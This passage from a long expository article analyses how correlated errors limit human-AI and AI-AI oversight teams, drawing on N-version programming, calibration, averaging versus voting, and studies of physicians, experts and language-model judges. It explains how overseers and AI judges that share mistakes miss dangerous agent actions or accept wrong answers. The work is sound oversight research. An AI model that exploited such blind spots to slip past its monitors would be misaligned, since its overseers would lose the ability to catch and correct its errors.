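d(pair) = √((d₁² + d₂² − 2ρ × d₁ × d₂) / (1 − ρ²)).

When ρ is 0, this reduces to √(d₁² + d₂²), the same as for Bahrami and colleagues' partners who exchange everything they saw. For a choice between two answers, an AI that is right 90% of the time has an ability of 1.81, and a human at 80% has 1.19. The formula then gives these results:

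| Latent correlation ρ | Corresponding phi between errors | Accuracy of the ideal pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 93.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 90.8% |
| 0.66 | 0.38 | 90.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 92.9% |

The gain vanishes when the correlation between the two scores equals the ratio of the two abilities, here 1.19/1.81 = 0.66, because the human's score then adds no information to the AI's. At that correlation, phi is close to the 0.41 that Shi and colleagues measured between human committees and AI models. If the model used here is right, a pair with these accuracies and that much overlap would gain almost nothing even from perfect use of confidence.

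The recovery at 0.9 looks strange because the best rule there, in effect, counts the human's confidence in an answer as evidence against that answer. When the two scores share that much noise, subtracting part of the human's score from the AI's cancels some of it. A real team would need to know the correlation very accurately to try this.

Steyvers and colleagues called a human-AI pair complementary if it outperformed both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. In their model, this is harder than beating the pair's better member, because a second machine also improves on the first unless the two are perfectly correlated. With a correlation of 0.33 between human and machine and 0.71 between two machines, values close to their estimates, the human at 80% accuracy and the AI at 90% are together right 91.2% of the time. This is better than the AI alone, but two such AIs would reach 91.7%. A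 human would have to be right about 82% of the time to be the better partner for this AI. If human and machine were uncorrelated, 70% would be enough.

The test of the model used 4,800 noisy images in 16 categories, 28,997 classifications by 145 people, and the output of five neural networks. The latent correlation was around 0.4 between a human and a network, about 0.7 between two humans, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Human-network pairs outperformed both human pairs and network pairs only within a fairly narrow range where the human and the network were about equally accurate, roughly as the model predicted.

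Confidence made a large difference to the mixed pairs. On the noisiest images, a simple combination of the two labels was right 63.6% of the time. Adding the people's ratings of low, medium or high confidence raised this to 68.6%, and adding the networks' confidence instead raised it to 70.7%. Using both, and correcting for the categories each judge tended to confuse, raised it to 74.8%.

### What calibrated probabilities leave out

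Steyvers and colleagues needed images with known correct labels to estimate the correlation and combine the scores this well. A team without such data has only the two stated probabilities. As described earlier, Peng and colleagues proved that any fixed rule that really combines these probabilities will sometimes do worse than either judge alone, even if both are calibrated.

The proof is a recipe for building a case that defeats any given rule. Take the rule "believe the more confident judge", and suppose the AI gives a 60% chance of a flaw while the human gives 30%. The human is further from 50%, so the rule calls the item sound. Now build the case:

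- Make three items with these probabilities, all of them flawed, so that the rule is wrong on all three.
- Add two sound items to which the AI also gives 60%. Three of its five items at 60% are now flawed, so the AI is calibrated.
- Add seven sound items to which the human also gives 30%. Three of the human's ten items at 30% are flawed, so the human is calibrated too.
- Let each judge be certain that the items added for the other are sound.

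The AI gets 10 of these 12 items right, the human gets 9, and the rule gets 9. If another 12 items are added with the roles swapped, each judge gets 19 of 24 right and the rule gets 18. The same construction works for a different rule, but it would need different numbers.

The theorem makes an exception for a judge who is certain, but not for one who is nearly certain. Suppose the AI gives each of 20 items a 95% chance of being flawed, and 19 of them are. The human also calls those 19 flawed but calls the remaining one sound. The AI is perfectly calibrated, yet it is wrong in the only disagreement. Its 95% is accurate across all 20 items, but the item the human disputes may be unlike the others. If the AI had given every item a 100% chance and been calibrated, all 20 would have been flawed, and any objection from the human would have been mistaken.

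Peng and colleagues therefore suggest one arrangement that is always safe with calibrated judges. One judge decides everything, and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. For example, a reviewer who has run a piece of code and seen it crash can overrule an AI that judged it correct, whatever probability the AI gave.

Anything more ambitious needs independent errors or data from past cases, like the data used in learning to defer. Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that it is also enough for the AI's errors to be negatively correlated with the human's. A decision maker can then choose a strategy that guarantees an improvement, even when unsure how good each side's information is.

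### Is there a correlation above which confidence cannot help?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) state in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that a rule based on verdicts and confidence can beat the better member of the pair only if the correlation between the two judges' errors (phi) is below a threshold. If this were right, a team could measure phi before deployment and know whether pairing was worth trying.

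The formula doesn't give usable thresholds. For two judges of equal accuracy a, it simplifies to a²/(1 − a). At 80% accuracy, that is 0.64/0.2 = 3.2, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The result is above 1 for any two equal judges who are right more than 62% of the time. A footnote limits the formula to judges near chance, but the main text gives a threshold of 0.8 for two judges at 80%.

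A threshold of 0.8 fails too. Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time and the correlation between their errors (phi) is 0.9. Both are right on 78.4% of items, both are wrong on 18.4%, and they disagree on 3.2%. If the more confident judge is right in 60% of the disagreements, the pair's accuracy is 78.4% + 1.9% = 80.3%. The gain is only 0.3 percentage points, but the theorem rules it out. Pairing two equally accurate judges improves accuracy whenever the more confident one is right in more than half of their disagreements, however rare those are. The proof by Guo and colleagues uses the same criterion and shows that confidence loses its value only as the correlation approaches 1.

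The data support a weaker conclusion, that pairs gain more when correlation is lower. Among 4,000 human-AI pairs built from the image dataset, those below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while those above it gained 0.3, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A gain that shrinks steadily as correlation rises would produce the same difference, so these averages don't establish a sharp cutoff.

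When one judge is more accurate than the other, whether choosing by confidence helps depends on how informative their confidence is and how correlated their errors are. If the AI is 90% accurate, the human is 80% accurate and their errors are independent, the AI is right in 69% of disagreements. Choosing by confidence improves on the AI alone only if it picks the right judge more often than that. If their errors are correlated with a phi of 0.4, the threshold rises to 80%. The pair also has fewer disagreements to gain from, because they disagree on 16.4% of items instead of 26%.

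### Calibration and discrimination

A judge's confidence is calibrated if the stated percentages match how often the judge is right, and it discriminates if it is higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. An AI that reports 90% confidence on every item and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but a router cannot use that confidence to decide which verdicts to trust.

Suppose the AI from the routing example reports 99% confidence on the items where it is right 96% of the time, and 98% where it is right 66% of the time. The AI is terribly calibrated, but a team that knows this can still send the items marked 98% to the human and reach 92.8%, as before. Routing needs discrimination because it depends only on which items the AI is less sure of. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that if a team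 keeps a fixed share of the AI's answers, rescaling confidence without changing the order of the items does not affect the accuracy of those answers.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The AI in the routing example has an AUC of 0.77.

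Improving an AI's calibration does little to help its confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, studied AI systems that answer only when they are confident enough. They found that rescaling confidence, the standard correction for an overconfident model, rarely changes how the model ranks items by confidence. Only methods that used richer information about each item improved the ranking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) notes that a model can be well calibrated on average while giving the same confidence to right and wrong answers, and reports this in some of its datasets.

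It also matters when a model is asked how confident it is. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared language models' stated confidence before and after solving a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, the AUC was 0.50 before and 0.79 after. A team that tried to save effort by asking the model in advance which problems to hand over would have done no better than choosing at random.

A less accurate AI can therefore make a better partner. For example, one AI might be right 90% of the time and equally confident about everything, while a second is right 88% of the time, with 96% accuracy on the 80% of items it is sure of and 56% on the rest. If a human who is right 80% of the time takes the items the second AI is unsure of, the team reaches 92.8%. With the first AI, the same human can't tell which items to take, so the team does best by always accepting the AI's answer, which gives 90%. Li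 and Steyvers derived conditions for such reversals in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They also found apparent cases in the image data, where a less accurate person with better discrimination did better with the same AI than a more accurate person.

Calibration matters when a team compares the AI's confidence with a fixed threshold or with the human's accuracy. A rule such as "send everything below 80% to the human" would send nothing from an AI that reports only 98% or 99%. A similar problem arises when the team combines the two judgments. If their errors are independent and the human is right 80% of the time, the team should side with the human in a disagreement whenever the AI's true chance of being right is below 80%. If the AI reports 98% on cases where it is right 66% of the time, the team would side with the AI when it should side with the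 human.

In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers demonstrated the effect of calibration by keeping an image classifier's answers the same and changing only its stated confidence. The error rate of the human-classifier combination moved toward the classifier's own when the classifier was very overconfident, and toward the human's when it was very underconfident. With calibrated confidence, the combination was wrong on 2.9% of images, compared with 4.6% for the human and 6.1% for the classifier. Calibration is also easier to repair than discrimination. As few as ten labeled examples were enough to fit the combination, whereas better discrimination usually requires a better model.

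Even confidence scores with excellent discrimination identify only the items the AI is likely to get wrong. Relying on the human for those items reduces errors only if the human is right more often than the AI on them, and many may be hard for people too.

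## Why do judges who never confer still err together?

Two judges who never confer can still get the same items wrong because those items are hard. Software engineers ran into this problem decades before anyone used an AI as an overseer. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on every input, and a vote decides the output, so that a mistake in one version is outvoted by the others.

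Engineers also used pairs of programs to check each other. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs produced different results. Neither arrangement catches a mistake that both programs make, because their outputs then match.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

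*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the first large experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the faults that the programs shared.

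The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once.

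Some pairs overlapped far more than that. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program written by a stranger across the country failed on 936. By chance, they should have failed together less than once, but the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginia program failed on.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of the points. The angle is 0° if the other two points lie in the same direction and 180° if they lie in opposite directions, and more than one student forgot the second case. One program failed 231 times for this reason, and a second program failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first failed too.

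Four other students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made programs fail together on only eight inputs. The same misconception can therefore produce errors on different items, so a team needs to compare two judges' verdicts as well as their methods to learn how much their errors overlap.

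Knight and Leveson doubted that an unclear specification had caused the shared errors, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities and they had rewritten it. They thought the more likely cause was that some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

### How difficulty makes errors coincide

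Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out what uneven difficulty does to a set of independently written programs. Their model applies equally well to overseers. Let θ be the difficulty of an item, meaning the share of all the judges a team might have picked who would get that item wrong. If the team picks two judges at random and they don't confer, the chance that both get the item wrong is θ × θ. Averaging over all items gives

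share both wrong = average of θ² = (average θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is how often the judges would be wrong together if their errors were independent. The variance is never negative, so judges picked this way are wrong together at least that often.

Suppose judges have a 2% chance of error on half of the items and a 38% chance on the other half. Each judge errs on 20% of items overall. Two judges are both wrong on 0.04% of the easy items and 14.44% of the hard ones, which averages 7.24%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The difference of 3.24 percentage points equals the variance in error rate across items, and it corresponds to a correlation (phi) of about 0.20 between the judges' errors.

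Even when two judges never confer, an error by one makes an error by the other more likely. If the first judge gets an item wrong, there is a 95% chance that the item is hard, so the second judge's chance of error rises from 20% to 36%. The judges err independently on each individual item, but not across a mixture of easy and hard ones. Looking only at flawed items, or only at sound ones, doesn't make their errors independent, because either group can include both easy and hard items. Eckhardt and Lee prove that in their model, errors are independent only if all items are equally difficult, apart from items that practically never occur.

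The effect can be much larger for accurate judges, whose few errors may all fall on the same few items. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two such programs fail together on 0.37% of inputs, 110 times the rate expected if they failed independently. When one fails, the other also fails about 64% of the time.

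This matters most under an "either may flag" rule. Littlewood and colleagues describe an industrial plant's protection system in which either of two programs can order a shutdown. If the items in the 2% and 38% example are dangerous actions by an AI agent, and either of two overseers can stop them, both overseers would miss 7.24% of the actions, rather than the 4% suggested by multiplying their error rates.

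The same problem affects larger panels. The table shows the error rates of a majority vote when every judge errs on 20% of items and the difficulty is distributed in one of three ways.

| Judges voting | All items: 20% chance of error | Half at 2%, half at 38% | Three quarters at 5%, one quarter at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 16.2% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 14.2% | 19.2% |
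| Very many | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Eckhardt and Lee asked whether adding software versions beyond some best number does harm. In the last column, the best panel size is three. Most judges get the hardest quarter of the items wrong, so a larger panel is more likely to get them wrong too. These items have the same effect as the misleading evidence in Dietrich and List's model of juries.

An item is "difficult" here if many judges err on it, even if they all found it easy, as the students who forgot the 180° case presumably did. Difficulty also depends on who the judges are and how they work, so a team can change it by choosing different judges.

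### Judges who find different items hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to pairs whose members work by different methods, so that each has its own difficulty for every item. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance:

share both wrong = (average θ of A) × (average θ of B) + covariance of the two difficulties.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose judge A has a 2% chance of error on half of the items and 38% on the rest, while judge B has the reverse. Each still errs on 20% of items overall, but both are wrong on only 2% × 38% = 0.76% of items. This is less than a fifth of the 4% expected if their errors were independent, and the phi is about −0.20.

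A second judge who finds different items hard can be valuable even if they are worse overall. Suppose judge B errs on 50% of the items that are easy for judge A and on 20% of those that are hard for A. B is wrong on 35% of all items, far more than A. But A and B are both wrong on only 4.3%, whereas A and another judge just like A are both wrong on 7.24%. The benefit depends on B's accuracy on the items that A tends to get wrong. Littlewood and colleagues point out that B may also work very differently from A and mostly fail on different items, yet be so unreliable that it misses more of A's errors than a second A would.

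It is unclear how often real judges differ this much. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative one in data from another experiment, in which errors were deliberately planted, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case contrived.

AI models have made it easy to try many more combinations. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 initial tests. More than half of those 48 never failed on a million further inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

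Using a different agent or language often made no difference to which inputs a program failed on. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle.

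Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues tried every possible trio of the 48 programs, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This somewhat overstates the benefit over a typical program, because more than half of the 387 comes from a single program with 10,469 failures. If failures had been independent, trios would have averaged only about 0.3 failures across the million inputs. Knight and Leveson's data show a similar shortfall. According to Littlewood and colleagues, voting by trios of student programs reduced failures about tenfold on average, whereas independent failures would have meant a reduction of more than 600-fold. Some trios were also considerably less reliable than some single programs.

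Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. A single program passed all the tests for its problem 88% of the time, and a majority of five programs did so 91% of the time. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Mixing models helped far more than varying the programming language or the prompt, but even programs that failed on different tests often contained the same fault.

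Part of this shortfall may come from difficulty alone. The independence baseline that Nogueira and colleagues use treats all the tests for a problem as equally hard, so even programs that share only the problem would fall short of it. To limit this effect when measuring how often programs fail together, the researchers analyzed ordinary tests and edge cases separately. A team can do the same with overseers by measuring the correlation between two judges separately on easy and hard items. If the correlation mostly disappears, difficulty explains most of it. If it remains, the judges probably share something more specific, such as a misconception.

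A human and an AI differ more in background than two AI models do, but only measurement can show how much their errors overlap.

### Why averaging numbers is safer than voting

When judges give numbers instead of verdicts, disagreement has a guaranteed benefit. Suppose a human and an AI each estimate how many of a chatbot's last 100 answers contain an error. The human says 40 and the AI says 70, so their average is 55. If the truth is 60, the squared errors, which statisticians usually use, are 400 for the human, 100 for the AI and 25 for the average.

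An identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in the 1990s, the *ambiguity decomposition*, explains the result:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the judges − average squared distance of the judges from their average.

Here the judges' average squared error is 250. Each judge's estimate is 15 away from their average of 55, so the last term is 15² = 225, and the squared error of the average is 250 − 225 = 25. Social scientists call this identity the diversity prediction theorem, a name from Scott Page's work on the wisdom of crowds.

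The last term can't be negative, so the squared error of the average is never higher than the judges' average squared error, and it is lower whenever they disagree. This holds for every item, whatever the true value is and however correlated the judges are. Correlation reduces the benefit only by making the judges disagree less.

But averaging is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the judges' mean squared error, whereas complementarity requires beating the better judge. If the truth in the example were 75, the disagreement term would still be 225, and the average's squared error would be 400, below the judges' mean of 625 but well above the AI's 25. For a given item, the average of two estimates beats the better one only if the truth lies between them and the worse estimate is less than three times as far from the truth as the better one. The original example meets both conditions,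 since the human was 20 too low and the AI 10 too high. With the truth at 75, the first condition fails because both are too low.

Judges of the same kind are often wrong in the same direction. If human reviewers tend to underestimate the number of errors by 10, averaging more of their estimates evens out individual fluctuations but leaves the underestimate of 10. An AI that tends to overestimate by 10 would cancel it. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) proves that averaging machine-learning models from a single family leaves their bias unchanged, while mixing sufficiently different families reduces it below the average bias of the members.

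Wood and colleagues also warn that people often cite the ambiguity decomposition to explain why all ensembles work, when in this form it covers only squared error and plain averages. They derive similar identities for other ways of scoring. For probabilities scored logarithmically, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, the matching way to combine judgments is to average the logarithms of their odds. If two judges say 70% and 97%, this gives about 90%, whereas the plain average is 83.5%. With either method, the combined judgment scores at least as well as the judges do on average.

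### How much weight does the weaker judge deserve?

A team that knows how large the two judges' errors usually are can do better than a plain average. Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for combining two forecasts in 1969. Let a and h be the standard deviations of the AI's and the human's errors, and r the correlation between those errors. If neither judge is systematically too high or too low, and the human gets weight w and the AI 1 − w, the error variance of the combined estimate is

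(1 − w)² × a² + w² × h² + 2w(1 − w) × r × a × h.

The weight that makes this as small as possible is

w = (a² − r × a × h) / (a² + h² − 2r × a × h).

The numerator is zero when the correlation r equals a/h. The weaker judge's estimate then adds nothing to the stronger judge's, as in Steyvers and colleagues' model of confidence scores, so it should get no weight.

Take an AI whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 and a human whose errors have one of 15.

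| Correlation r | Best weight for the human | Error with the best weights | Error of the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| 0.67 | 0% | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| 0.9 | −64% | 8.8 | 12.2 |

At a correlation of 0.4, even the best weights improve on the AI by only 4%. At 0.67, the team should ignore the human.

Above that correlation, the human's best weight is negative. If the AI says 70 and the human says 80, the formula at r = 0.9 gives about 64, lower than both. The two judges share most of their errors, and the human's errors are larger, so when the human's estimate is above the AI's, both are probably too high.

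Few teams should try this. If the true correlation is 0.6 and the team uses the weights for 0.9, its error rises to 13.1, compared with 10 if it followed the AI. A team that doesn't know the correlation precisely could give the weaker judge a small positive weight, or none.

### When disagreement makes a vote worse

A yes-or-no vote offers no guarantee like the one for averages. Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, derived the closest equivalent for an odd number of voters:

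error of the majority = average error of the voters − good diversity + bad diversity.

Both kinds of diversity measure how many voters dissent from the majority. Dissent is good when the majority is right, because the dissenters' errors don't change the result, and bad when the majority is wrong, because their correct votes don't change it either.

Take three voters who are each right on six items out of ten. If they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong on four items. Brown and Kuncheva describe the best and worst ways of rearranging the errors:

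| How the errors fall on ten items | Items with disagreement | Majority wrong on |
|---|---|---|
| All three err on the same four items | 0 | 4 |
| Two are right on nine items, nobody on the tenth | 9 | 1 |
| All three are right on four items, only one on each of the other six | 6 | 6 |

The voters in the last row disagree on six items, yet they do worse than three copies of one voter because the majority is wrong each time they split. Averaging numbers avoids this because a lone judge who is right still pulls the average toward the truth, whereas in a vote that judge doesn't change the result.

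Littlewood and Miller found the same contrast in software. When any one version can trigger the safe response, they showed how best to spread different methods across the versions. For two-out-of-three voting, they found no simple rule that a project could rely on in practice. Littlewood and colleagues add that three versions built by different methods can be less reliable than three built by one method, even if all the methods are equally reliable on average.

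Small panels also depend more on luck. Brown and Kuncheva simulated many panels drawn from the same pool of weak classifiers. Good and bad diversity varied widely among panels of three, so some panels did much better than their members and others did worse. Panels of 1,001 all performed about equally well. A team with two or three judges therefore can't assume that its panel will do as well as the average panel in a study.

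In a pair that settles disagreements by tossing a coin, good and bad diversity cancel exactly. If the pair has a better way of choosing and both judges are equally accurate, then

gain in accuracy = share of items on which they disagree × (how often the pair picks the right verdict − ½).

Suppose each judge errs on 20% of items and the pair picks the right verdict in 60% of disagreements, perhaps by following whoever is more confident. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of items, and the pair is 3.2 percentage points more accurate than either judge alone. If they find the same items hard, as in the example with error rates of 2% and 38%, they disagree on 25.5% and gain 2.6 points. If each finds the other's hard items easy, they disagree on 38.5% and gain 3.8 points. If the pair settled 70% of disagreements correctly instead of 60%, all three gains would double.

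## Do humans and AI systems make different mistakes?

Researchers test whether a human and an AI err on different items by having both judge the same items separately and comparing each verdict with the correct answer. Humans and AI systems usually err on the same items more often than they would by chance, but less often than two AI systems do.

### Doctors and language models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written case descriptions from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for medical professionals. Physicians had given 40,762 responses to these cases, each listing one or more diagnoses in order of likelihood. The researchers gave the same descriptions to five language models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

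To combine the answers, software first matched each diagnosis to a code in a standard medical vocabulary, so that synonyms counted as the same answer. Each diagnosis then earned points from every physician or model that listed it, equal to the weight of that physician or model divided by the rank they gave the diagnosis. Each model had its own weight, based on its accuracy on a separate set of cases, while all physicians had the same weight. Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 ranks pulmonary embolism first, and a model with a weight of 1.2 ranks pneumonia first and pulmonary embolism third. Pulmonary embolism gets 1 + 1.2/3 = 1.4 points and pneumonia gets 1.2, so pulmonary embolism is the pair's first choice.

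Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and all five pooled together outperformed 85% of physicians. Adding a single physician still improved every model. Adding one model improved individual physicians and nearly all groups of physicians. Even the weakest model, which did worse than the average physician, usually helped a little. Groups gained more from adding either of the two best models than from adding another physician.

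The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those. Physicians missed it in 49% of cases, and the models had listed it in 31% to 51% of those. If the extremes of these ranges belong to the same two models, as the arithmetic suggests, we can calculate for the best and worst models how often both the model and the physician were right, both were wrong, only the model was right, or only the physician was right.

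| | Both list it | Only the physician | Only the model | Neither | phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the fewest misses | 41% | 10% | 25% | 24% | 0.3 |
| Model with the most misses | 31% | 20% | 15% | 34% | 0.3 |

Physicians could supply a diagnosis that even the best model had missed in about one case in ten. Groups of five physicians did better, listing 55% to 65% of the diagnoses that a model missed.

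Pooling works well here partly because the medical vocabulary contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers are spread over many diagnoses while correct answers add up on one. When both members of a pair were wrong, a physician and a model were less likely to have ranked the same diagnosis first than two models were.

A hospital would probably see a smaller improvement than the study found. The platform's editors may favor instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues call the improvement an upper bound for clinical practice. Physicians could also list fewer than five diagnoses, which gave them fewer chances to include the right one. These models are now old, and current ones would probably leave fewer errors for physicians to correct.

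### Predicting the results of experiments

In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked 171 neuroscientists which of two summaries of a published study was real and which had altered results. The neuroscientists gave 503 judgments on 100 such pairs and were right about 70% of the time. Three versions of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, did the same task. Each chose the summary whose text was more predictable to the model, and the size of the difference in predictability served as its confidence.

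To combine the judgments, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds that the first version is real = b + w₁ × (human's signed confidence) + w₂ × (model's signed confidence).

Signed confidence is positive if the judge chose the first version and negative if the judge chose the second. For each item, the researchers estimated the constant b and the weights using only the other 99 items. Although the models were more accurate than the experts, every team of one, two or three models improved when a human joined.

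When the researchers set everyone's confidence to the same value, adding a human no longer reliably improved the teams, as one would expect from the mathematics of two votes. But confidence does not always matter this much. On the noisy images from Steyvers and colleagues' study, the regression combined human and machine judgments just as well without using confidence.

Yáñez and colleagues avoided the best models available because a much better model can leave a human with nothing to add. Their result shows that a less accurate human can help, but only when the gap in accuracy is moderate.

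Human and AI errors were much more alike in a study of forecasts. Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.96 between people's errors and those of GPT-5 models on questions about future events, and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. These figures account for the size and direction of each error, so they are not comparable with phi. If a person and a model both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are 70 points too low, even if nobody could have known better. Some of the 0.96 may therefore reflect unpredictable events rather than shared mistakes.

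Byun and Wilder also tried prompts that told the models to think differently from people. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. In that case, combining the forecasts reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

### How alike are AI systems?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer.

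| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models made more similar mistakes. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company raised the rate by about 2 points. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, even when comparing only models from different developers.

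Studies from 2026 show that this overlap persists when models act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation (phi) between their errors was 0.39, so by the formula for correlated panels, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time; if their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

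Difficulty explains only a little of the overlap between models' errors. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items with similar levels of disagreement between human annotators, the average phi fell to 0.06. Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of how difficult an item is for models, but the models clearly have something more specific in common than errors on difficult items.

The errors of newer, more accurate AI judges overlap even more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

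Choosing models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent them from making the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the two models with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Anthropic and Google. Company mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, where the correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Its 21 judges were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

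Models that differ more in ability or design make less similar errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of much smaller models with freely available weights. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90% to 91.5%, though GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves reached 93.3%. On two text-classification tasks in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), generative models' errors overlapped about 2.2 times as much with one another's as with those of RoBERTa, an older kind of language model.

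### Why a second AI adds less than its accuracy suggests

The table compares two possible partners for an AI that is right 90% of the time, a second AI of equal accuracy and a human who is right 80% of the time. It uses correlations close to those that Hossain and colleagues found between leading models and that Zöller and colleagues' figures imply for physicians.

| Partner | phi | Opportunity | Risk | Oracle |
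|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second AI, if errors were independent | 0 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 99.0% |
| Second AI, with overlapping errors | 0.56 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 94.0% |
| Human | 0.3 | 4.4% | 14.4% | 94.4% |

Because the two AIs share many mistakes, the second AI can correct less than half as many of the first AI's errors as it could without the overlap. The human can correct slightly more than the second AI can, despite making twice as many mistakes. But the human is wrong in most disagreements with the first AI, while the second AI is right in half of its disagreements with the first.

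The two correlations in the table come from different tasks, so they are only roughly comparable. Shi and colleagues measured both on the same safety-related items and found a phi of 0.41 between humans and models and 0.60 between two models.

Shared errors do the most harm when one AI checks another's answers. Suppose a judge model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly and accepts another model's answer only when both chose the same option. If the two models erred independently and picked wrong options at random, the judge would accept 20% × 1/3 = 6.7% of the other model's wrong answers. If the judge instead erred on half of the questions the other model gets wrong, and picked the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it would accept 50% × 60% = 30% of the wrong answers.

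Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used leaderboard models as judges. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company. They underrated models that were more accurate, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others to 8,707 questions. The judges, which did not see the correct answers, gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, similarity and marks were still correlated, with coefficients of 0.35 to 0.65. One Qwen judge, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

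### What pushes human and AI errors together

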